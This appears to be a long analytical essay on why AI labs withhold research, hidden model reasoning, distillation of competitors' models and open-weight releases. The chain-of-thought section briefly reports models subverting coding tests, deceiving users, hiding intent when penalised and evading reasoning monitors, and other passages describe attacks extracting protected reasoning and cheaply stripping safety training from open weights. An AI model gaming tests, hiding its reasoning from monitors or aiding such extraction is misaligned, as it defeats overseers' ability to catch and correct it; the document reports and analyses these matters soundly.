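In January 2016 Sutskever told his OpenAI co-founders that it was acceptable not to share the science behind AI. By 2023 two of OpenAI's main competitors were also holding back research papers. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, argues that publishing some of its work would speed up AI development. Google DeepMind, which Google formed in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain, mostly points to commercial pressure.

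### Anthropic's acceleration argument

*Core views on AI safety*, an Anthropic essay dated 8 March 2023, says that the company generally doesn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This research makes models better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient. Anthropic distinguishes it from "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and from "alignment science", which tests how well such training works.

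The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI improves through more training data, more computation and better algorithms, and it has been improving fast.
2. Nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably.
3. Rapid progress leaves less time to find out, and it may start races in which companies or governments deploy systems they can't trust.
4. A published algorithm can improve the models of every developer who reads about it, including those who do little safety work.
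5. A lab that wants more time should therefore keep such methods to itself and publish what makes systems safer.

Anthropic's policy depends on the fourth step, though Anthropic doesn't spell it out. In the essay, Anthropic says it builds large models despite these worries because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledges a difficult trade-off, since research meant to make AI safer could hasten the deployment of dangerous systems.

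A figure in the essay's footnotes allows a rough estimate of how long secrecy can delay other developers. Anthropic expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, which is about ten doublings, or one every six months. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, withholding it delays a developer who is keeping up with that trend by about six months, or less if the developer discovers the method independently or hires somebody who knows it. A university with a fixed budget is delayed much longer, because it can't make up the difference by buying more chips.

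Capabilities research is also hard to separate from safety research. Anthropic counts RLHF, the training on human ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4, as safety research, but concedes that it also generates economic value and that people in AI safety dispute the classification. Publishing improvements to RLHF helps competitors build assistants that customers will pay for, which probably speeds up the race between labs. But a company that cared only about its profits would have kept those improvements secret, so Anthropic's willingness to publish them is some evidence that its stated concern for safety is sincere.

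### The Claude model of 2022

Anthropic also applied the argument to a finished model. It trained the first version of Claude, its main language model, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had begun deploying Claude by March 2023, because the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

Holding back a chatbot is better evidence of sincerity than leaving papers unpublished, because a start-up that does so gives up customers and publicity. ChatGPT succeeded after its release that November, so Anthropic may have passed up the chance to be first. The sacrifice looks larger in hindsight, since nobody knew in the spring how popular chatbots would be. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to wait. It was about a year old and may have lacked the computing power to serve the public, or the model may not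 have been ready. Anthropic's essay gives no test results for the 2022 model, so readers can't check how far ahead of public systems it was.

Waiting to release a model until competitors had nearly caught up made sense as a way to limit acceleration risk. Launching a model well ahead of anything public shows competitors what is possible and pushes them to catch up, and a later launch does this less. But under such a rule the least cautious developer sets the pace, because the others can release similar models each time it launches one.

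Anthropic wrote that the gap had narrowed but did not say it had closed. A reader noticed this in a LessWrong reply to the essay, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. An Anthropic employee had recently told the reader that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities for the sake of its research, but not at the very front. Yet Claude seemed to have been ahead of the public state of the art when Anthropic released it. The reader suggested that Claude might have been behind other labs' private models, but still feared that local competition between OpenAI and Anthropic was speeding up progress.

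### What Anthropic gains from not publishing

A company that sells models benefits when competitors don't know how it builds them. In *Anthropic*, a set of published reading notes, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees. He expects all of them to face enormous pressure to accelerate, and thinks a claim to resist that pressure needs extended justification.

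The objection has become stronger since 2023. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a shift from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards selling models to Amazon and the military. In July 2026 Anthropic's website still included the sentence about not publishing capabilities work, and a link further down the same page advertised Claude Opus 5 as "a step change improvement" for its product line.

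Anthropic could reply that it has to sell models to pay for safety research on large ones. That would explain the sales, but they also give Anthropic a commercial reason for secrecy, which would be enough on its own. The acceleration argument explained Anthropic's behaviour well in 2022, when the company kept both the model and the method to itself. It now explains why Anthropic withholds methods, but not why it launches models. A launch lets competitors measure a new model and try to match it, and can spur them at least as much as a technical paper would.

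The best account of Anthropic's practice in 2025 is *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved there from Google DeepMind. As he understood the rule, Anthropic publishes safety research because it thinks safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, but doesn't publish its work on training the best models and designing products because it doesn't regard that work as research. The rule covers roughly the same work as the 2023 policy, but Carlini's explanation doesn't mention acceleration, and any software company might describe its product development in the same way.

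Carlini had not yet started work at the company he was describing. He had spent more than 20 hours talking to its staff, from the founders to junior researchers, and admitted that he had received some assurances that others might not get. He also wrote that nobody should ever trust a company completely.

Anthropic's leaders still argued in 2026 that AI was advancing too fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September, and Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, supported him, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview the same year, it was mainly concerned about misuse by hackers rather than the pace of AI development.

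### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google's researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In 2023 Google decided that its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cited the Washington Post. This is a commercial condition rather than a safety one, since putting a dangerous finding into a product doesn't make it safer to publish.

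When Carlini left DeepMind in March 2025, he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had published his recent work only by forcing it through regardless of the rules. He works on machine learning security, and he thinks research in that field should be open by default. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers, and kept the details of his complaints private.

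On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times published a fuller account based on seven current and former DeepMind research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a long extract. DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now.

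According to *Shifting Tides*, Berkowitz's blog summary, the article described two blocked papers, one that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4 and one that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. DeepMind apparently blocked the second to avoid looking hostile to OpenAI, a reason ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* also gives.

DeepMind responded that it follows a responsible disclosure policy, under which a company gets time to fix a flaw before researchers publish it. This is a good safety reason to delay a paper but not to block it permanently, and fear of seeming hostile isn't a safety reason. If DeepMind refused the paper after OpenAI had had time to fix the flaw, the policy doesn't explain the refusal. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because the press summaries give neither the paper's title nor its dates. The policy is also irrelevant to the comparison with GPT-4, since a poor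 score is not a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit.

DeepMind said the wider changes would help its researchers by letting them know early which work they could publish, so that they wasted less effort. It added that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Some of these papers were on safety. Within a week of the Financial Times article, Clark (2025) discussed a new DeepMind paper on the technical safety of artificial general intelligence in *Import AI 407* and praised the company for being honest about the problem. Clark had by then left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

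In January 2026 Hassabis confirmed to Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant some research could no longer be shared as openly. He called this "a shame" but understandable. He listed less open research and memory chip shortages among the things slowing AI down, and thought slower progress might be good because society had a lot to think through first.

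Hassabis described slower progress as a possible benefit of secrecy that companies had adopted for business reasons. That account is more credible than a claim that DeepMind had acted for safety. He could easily have presented DeepMind's new rules as a safety measure, since he had warned Musk ten years earlier that open-sourcing AI was dangerous.

Some critics probably overstated how much the rules covered. In *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily again. But AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and the reported embargo applied to strategic work on generative AI. A shortage of people and computing power may be a greater threat to such projects. ITdaily reported that teams working on Gemini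 products had more access to resources than research teams.

### Secrets that leave with the staff

Keeping papers secret works poorly if the people who wrote them change jobs. Employees of leading labs often told Albergotti that staff moved between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis of public information by the data company Zeki. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

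Confidentiality agreements stop researchers from handing over documents, but a researcher who moves to another lab still knows which approaches failed. Withholding papers therefore probably hurts universities and small companies more than it hurts the large labs. This weakens the acceleration argument, because the speed of the large labs matters most. It also makes withholding papers less effective at protecting a company's lead. DeepMind has also used non-compete agreements to keep what its staff know from competitors, and some of these reportedly kept departing staff out of work for up to a year on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher now at Microsoft, said that somebody there contacted him every week in despair about how to escape the agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*.

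The rules may have encouraged people to leave. One person told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a "career killer" for a researcher. Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. A link between the two would fit Sutskever's view in 2016 that openness helped a lab recruit.

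The rules are unlikely to be the main cause. Current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned large pay offers, low morale and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. The most popular destination was Anthropic, which doesn't publish its capabilities research either. Its policy would appeal to safety and security researchers such as Carlini, but not to someone who wanted to publish a faster way to train language models.

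### What outsiders cannot see

The public knew that GPT-2 existed when OpenAI withheld it, but outsiders don't know that an unpublished paper exists, let alone its title or findings. An embargoed paper eventually appears, but readers can't tell it from one finished the week before. Carlini warned his readers that from the outside he might seem to have had no trouble publishing.

DeepMind's figure of hundreds of papers a year doesn't show how many it refused to publish. Even a few refusals can mislead readers if a company chooses them by result. Suppose its researchers compare its model with a competitor's on 20 tests, and each model wins ten. If the company publishes all ten wins but only two of the losses, readers will see its model ahead on 83 per cent of the published tests rather than half, even though each published result is accurate.

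Outsiders therefore depend on what staff tell them. Most of the Financial Times's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company in frustration may describe it unfairly. But the main claims match Carlini's signed account and what Hassabis later said. The evidence for the two blocked papers is weaker, since it consists of anonymous accounts that nobody can check against the papers.

Staff also took a legal risk by speaking out. In October 2026 it emerged that some of DeepMind's British contracts prohibited employees from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had just resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024, IBTimes UK reported. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Google also stopped including the lifelong restriction in new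 contracts, but did not say whether it would change existing ones. One employee told the Washington Post that the public often learned of harms and potential harms from AI only because staff spoke out, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

British law overrides such clauses when a worker acts in the public interest by disclosing certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as crimes or dangers to health and safety. An employee who reported that Google had hidden a serious danger would have a good claim to this protection, but revealing that managers had blocked an unflattering comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 probably would not qualify, because companies are usually free to keep their test results private.

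### The five checks for both labs

| Check | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Named threat | AI progress that outpaces safety work | Unfixed security flaws; no safety threat given for the embargo |
| Relevance | Strong for training methods | Strong for security flaws, none for poor test results |
| Consistency | Withholds methods but launches leading models | Reported refusals go beyond what its disclosure policy requires |
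| Condition for ending | Given for the early Claude, none for papers | Six months for strategic papers, none known for blocked ones |
| Outside check | None known | None known |

DeepMind does better than Anthropic on the fourth check, at least for its strategic papers, although its reason is commercial. A head start over competitors loses its value after some months, so a company has little to lose by setting a publication date. Acceleration risk could justify a time limit too. Anthropic's reasoning for deploying Claude implies that a method competitors have already discovered is safe to publish, because publishing it no longer speeds anyone up. Yet Anthropic set no time limit for withholding its papers. If it published the training methods of models that its competitors overtook long ago, it would show that it wasn't keeping them secret out of habit or for profit.

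Anthropic's 2023 essay announced a plan to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. Such an evaluation would test how dangerous a model is, not whether withholding a paper slows anyone down. Google DeepMind was slow to publish even its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six-page model card appeared three weeks after the model's public preview, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Either lab could let an auditor read a confidential list of the papers it had refused or delayed, with the reasons it gave the researchers. The auditor could then report how many refusals concerned safety and how many concerned competitors, without revealing any of the methods.

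## Hidden reasoning in models since o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI did not let users read that writing. Customers knew that the hidden text existed, whereas outsiders may never learn that a lab has blocked a research paper. Developers using the API also paid for every token of the hidden text.

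### Who can use a chain of thought

Asking a model to show its work began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved scores on mathematics tests by up to 340 per cent, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum. OpenAI built the technique into o1 through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74 per cent on the AIME, an exam for the best American school mathematicians, with one attempt per problem, and that GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, scored 12 per cent.

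A model's reasoning can help a user understand a bad answer. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model to add up a month's sales and the total is too high. The reasoning may show that the model counted refunds as sales, so she can correct her instructions. If she sees only the total, she has to guess what went wrong.

An auditor can search a model's reasoning for misconduct that the final answer doesn't reveal. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes catching models that subverted tests in coding tasks, deceived users or gave up when a problem was too hard. A competitor can use the same reasoning as worked solutions to train its own model.

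### The argument of September 2024

OpenAI explained its decision in a section of the o1 announcement headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought". It first said that if the reasoning is legible and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer, OpenAI can "read the mind" of the model and monitor it for signs that it is manipulating a user.

Monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehavior works only if OpenAI doesn't train the reasoning to look acceptable. A model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. But untrained reasoning may contain text that OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and the company did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". It instead showed ChatGPT users a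 summary written by a model, and taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

OpenAI wrote that, besides monitoring, it had considered user experience and competitive advantage in deciding to hide the reasoning, and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. As in the GPT-4 report, it gave both a safety reason and a commercial one without saying how much each mattered.

OpenAI later published good evidence for leaving the reasoning untrained. Its March 2025 study found that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In 2026, however, OpenAI reported that its Astra models could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions.

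These findings don't show that the reasoning has to be secret, because reading a chain of thought doesn't change the model that produced it. But if users could post embarrassing passages online, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model not to produce them, and the reasoning would become less useful for monitoring. Asimov's Addendum attributes this concern to OpenAI, and it is the best safety reason for keeping the raw text from the general public.

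When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed users the model's reasoning even though it had not applied its usual character training to that text. It warned users that the reasoning might contain wrong or half-formed ideas. A company can evidently publish reasoning that it has left largely untrained, at least for a while.

OpenAI's argument is even weaker as a reason to exclude vetted researchers. They can agree not to publish what they read, so their access creates little pressure to clean up the text. People who study harmful behaviour in models also expect to see some of it. OpenAI later gave such access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, letting it read GPT-5's reasoning in 2025. Asimov's Addendum proposed broader access, which would give businesses that use AI in critical applications the full reasoning, safety researchers enough data to test their methods,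 and regulators auditable records.

Without outside access, the public has to trust OpenAI's account of what its monitoring finds. Outsiders can't check the summaries either. Asimov's Addendum pointed out that no tools existed to assess how faithful a summary is to the full text, and a summary that left out the one sentence about cheating would look normal.

### Complaints and warning emails

Developers had the most reason to complain, because the API did not return even a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI suggested that they allow about 25,000 of o1-preview's maximum 32,768 output tokens for reasoning. A developer who used the full allowance could therefore pay for about three times as much hidden text as visible text.

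Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he was "not at all happy" with the decision to hide the model's reasoning. He builds software on language models, and said that not being able to see how a model had evaluated a complex prompt felt like a big step backwards. He took OpenAI's reference to "competitive advantage" to mean that it wanted to stop others from training their models on reasoning it had paid to develop.

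OpenAI also warned people who tried to extract the hidden text. In an email quoted by PC Gamer, the company told users to "halt this activity" and threatened to cut off their access to the reasoning models. One user claimed that just writing the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt had triggered the warning.

The emails make sense if OpenAI wanted to stop people from extracting the reasoning, but they don't show whether it feared copying or the exposure of unfiltered text. They could also deter someone testing the model for faults. Asking how o1 solved a riddle poses no obvious danger, so if the user was right about what triggered the email, the filter was too broad for either purpose.

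### DeepSeek's R1 and the spread of summaries

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its whole chain of thought. Users liked this, and it put pressure on Western developers to do the same. The blogger thezvi reports in *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA* that OpenAI, in a Reddit Q&A, promised a much more detailed view of its models' reasoning and credited R1 with changing its mind.

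Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote on Reddit that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", but added that power users, at least, wanted to see it. eWeek's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* includes his comment and describes the compromise OpenAI adopted in early February, which gave users of its new o3-mini model a fuller account of the reasoning but not the original text. OpenAI told eWeek that the raw version was hard to understand. A further processing step simplified it, removed anything unsafe and translated it into the user's language.

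TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that developers had struggled to adjust their prompts when they could see only a high-level overview of the reasoning, so the change helped them. Competition explains the timing of the change better than safety does. After R1's release, customers could get visible reasoning elsewhere, and competitors had another source of it to train on. But R1 did not make o3-mini's raw reasoning any safer to read, and OpenAI still needed to leave that reasoning untrained. The filter for unsafe passages fits OpenAI's worry about unsuitable text, though it would also spare the company embarrassment.

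Other developers began showing less of their models' reasoning. Anthropic introduced summaries of longer reasoning with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, and customers who needed the full text had to arrange access with its sales staff. Google had shown the raw reasoning of its early Gemini "thinking" models but switched to summaries the same month, and developers complained. By the end of 2025, summaries were the usual offering at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In November 2026 OpenAI's users could normally see final answers, reasoning summaries and the model's interactions with tools, but not the exact reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

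### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the responses. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

A model's reasoning is especially useful for training another model, because the student can imitate the route to a solution as well as the solution. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives these figures and reports that American labs now spend more than half of their computing on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model has to find solutions largely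 by trial and error. A student can learn from the successful attempts without using computing on the failed ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic said in September that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and had used a single fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning.

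Hiding the reasoning stops only some of this copying. MiniMax mainly wanted to copy Claude's coding and tool use, which are visible in its ordinary output. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades as rewards in training. It also gave Claude finished responses and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. That text can be good training material even if it doesn't match the reasoning Claude actually used, so competitors can get something similar even when a lab hides the original.

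Attackers also found ways to extract the original reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that operators active since early July 2026 had manipulated the company's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of the tighter controls OpenAI introduced in response. Classifiers check whether a model is leaking its reasoning through the instructions it sends to outside tools, and the API discards earlier reasoning if a user edits the messages that came before it. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

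### Copies without safeguards

By 2026 the labs were presenting distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anthropic argued in February that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, made a similar claim that month in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which calls chains of thought a prime target. Weil had spoken of "competitive distillation" in 2025, but in November 2026 OpenAI called it "adversarial distillation" and began its argument with the risk that a copied model would help with attacks that the original would refuse.

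The mechanism is plausible. Some of a lab's safeguards are filters that run on its own servers, and a student model can't learn those from the teacher model's answers. The student also learns few refusals if its developer collects only useful responses. It may still learn dangerous skills from harmless examples, because a model trained to find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

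Developers can add their own safeguards to a distilled model, or leave them out of one they trained without copying anyone. Distillation mainly lets a less careful developer get a capable model sooner and more cheaply. Researchers put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. If he is right, stopping distillation entirely would delay dangerous abilities in Chinese models by a further three to six months at most. That could be valuable if defenders used the time to patch software, but hiding the reasoning would achieve only part of that delay, since distillers can also learn from answers.

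OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what a normal user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computing tested, and the other copy did better with less computing, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

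OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning could limit the transfer of offensive skills. The study gives this some support, because a well-funded attacker would probably use as much compute as possible. But serious distillers also use reinforcement learning, so their results would be closer to the second result, where the advantage was no longer general. OpenAI ran the study itself, and measured how much skill the student model gained but not whether it lost any safeguards.

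Others doubt the labs' framing. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) argues that American companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, so they have an obvious commercial interest in stopping cheap copies, and that they are presenting this as a national security issue. It adds that these companies arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. China has publicly rejected the accusations. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the use of American models' output had spread from research into mainstream industry. But Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal, and that it can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

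Anthropic said its latest measures had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent, and it might lose 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result. A company that cared only about profit might also accept that loss, because the measures protect Anthropic from competitors who could offer something similar for less. The loss is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be for most safety measures. Anthropic also linked its case to American export controls, which are meant to preserve what it called a "competitive advantage" over foreign labs.

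### Reading without copying

A customer who wants to know why a program failed may need to read only one chain of thought, while a distiller needs many. But limiting how many each account can see would not separate the two, because a distiller with 24,000 fraudulent accounts could collect 800,000 examples by taking about 33 from each. Labs therefore have a sound reason not to show raw reasoning to everyone who signs up, though it doesn't apply to a hospital or safety institute whose identity the lab has checked and whose use it can monitor.

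The need for such access has grown as models have begun to carry out long tasks with little human involvement. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise these models, known as agents. He concedes that a chain of thought is not always reliable. But it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and someone who sees it may be able to intervene before the agent deletes or damages anything. Hiding the reasoning to prevent misuse of copied models therefore makes it harder for users to catch accidents with the original.

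In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) work on antidistillation, which aims to make a model's visible reasoning less useful for training another model. If it worked well, labs would have less reason to withhold the reasoning from ordinary customers. But altering the reasoning to hinder copying may also make it a less accurate record of what the model did, so auditors would still need the original.

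## Open weights at Meta and OpenAI

A developer gives up far more control by publishing a model's weights than by showing users the model's reasoning. Meta and OpenAI have both changed course on publishing weights. Meta published the weights of its main language models from 2023, kept a new generation closed in April 2026, and opened some of its models again later that year. OpenAI published no language model's weights between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. A change made because of risk should follow a new finding about what the models could do or what attackers could already get elsewhere, while a change made for business reasons should follow a shift in what the company sold or how it stood against its competitors.

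### Meta opens its models

When Meta introduced LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial use, saying it wanted to prevent misuse. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online. In July, Meta published Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI*.

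Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his main safety case for openness in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open-source software had historically been more secure because more people could examine it. Time reported that he also expected governments and large companies to keep smaller actors from deliberately misusing the models, since they would have similar models and more computing power. This argument fits threats such as spam or hacking better than biological weapons. A defender can use extra computing power to filter messages or find software flaws first, but a government with more chips still has to find a biological attacker or make a vaccine. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, also objected, telling Time that some large actors are authoritarian states, which he expected to use models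 like Llama to hold on to power.

Zuckerberg openly gave business reasons for releasing Llama. Apple's control over its phones had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not rely on selling access to models, as Fortune (2025) recalled a year later. OpenAI, which sold access to GPT-4, could not have said the same. Meta was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, and free models gave developers a reason to build on its technology. Its view of the risks and its business position both favoured release, so the open Llama models don't show which mattered more.

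### Meta closes its best models and reopens others

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to open-source less.

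Meta had not been especially careful with its existing models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that Meta had just released Llama 4, its most advanced series, without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that Llama 4 had performed below expectations. Meta responded to its weak position by hiring a new research team and, according to *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner), prioritizing proprietary models it could charge for. It released the first of these, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without public weights.

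The new team may also have seen the risks differently. Its head, Alexandr Wang, had co-written a paper on AI and national security before he joined Meta. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that open-weight AI increases the risk that terrorists will use AI for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known advocate of openness, left the company. So some of the people who withheld Muse Spark's weights may sincerely have thought openness dangerous, although Meta had recruited them to catch up.

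On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer with one graphics card. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes this as a partial return to openness by a company that had turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta said it had evaluated Muse Glimmer against its safety framework before release.

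Zuckerberg published another essay the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that he still acknowledged the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and AI systems that escape human control. To address these risks, he proposed having several competing AI systems that could check one another. He also promised to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

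On 15 October Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Meta had given it extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without outside guardrails. Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models behind an API, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). In Meta's own results, the open Muse Spark scored 76.4 on a coding test, against 85 for Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3, but it beat Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools.

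Releasing Muse Spark in October may have added little risk, because people could already download a model that was better at some tasks. But Meta now had a stronger product to sell, so giving Muse Spark away would cost it less than in April. Safety concerns and commercial interests could each lead a company to release older models while withholding its best one.

Giving away the second-strongest AI makes less sense as a response to concentrated power, the danger that Zuckerberg stressed in August, because it does little about a few companies' control of the strongest. Meta's business position predicts its choices better across the whole period. Meta published its best models while it had no plan to charge for them, and stopped when it had one. Risk can't be ruled out as a cause, because the models also became more capable in those years. The safety explanation would be stronger if test results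 showed what made Muse Wonder more dangerous to release than Muse Spark.

### Why safeguards don't survive release

Even a company with no commercial interest would have reason to hesitate before publishing weights, because it can't recall them and people who download them can remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews the evidence on how little money and data this takes. One group undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing. Another subverted the safeguards of open models with about a hundred training examples. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning a model on harmless material can make it more willing to answer dangerous requests.

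Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model, using its developer's fine-tuning service. But the developer of a closed model can notice such an attempt and cut off the customer. Muse Spark's open version lacks this safeguard, so its extra safety training will work better against casual misuse than against anyone prepared to retrain the model.

This also limits what ordinary safety tests can show. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, that figure applies only to the model as released, which attackers can then modify. A useful test for an open-weight model has to measure what it can do after someone has deliberately made it more dangerous. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss.

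### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss

In 2022, Altman proposed releasing an open model to make it harder for rivals to raise money, but OpenAI dropped the plan. It returned to the idea after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Altman said in a Reddit session that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. In the same session, the company promised to show more of its models' reasoning.

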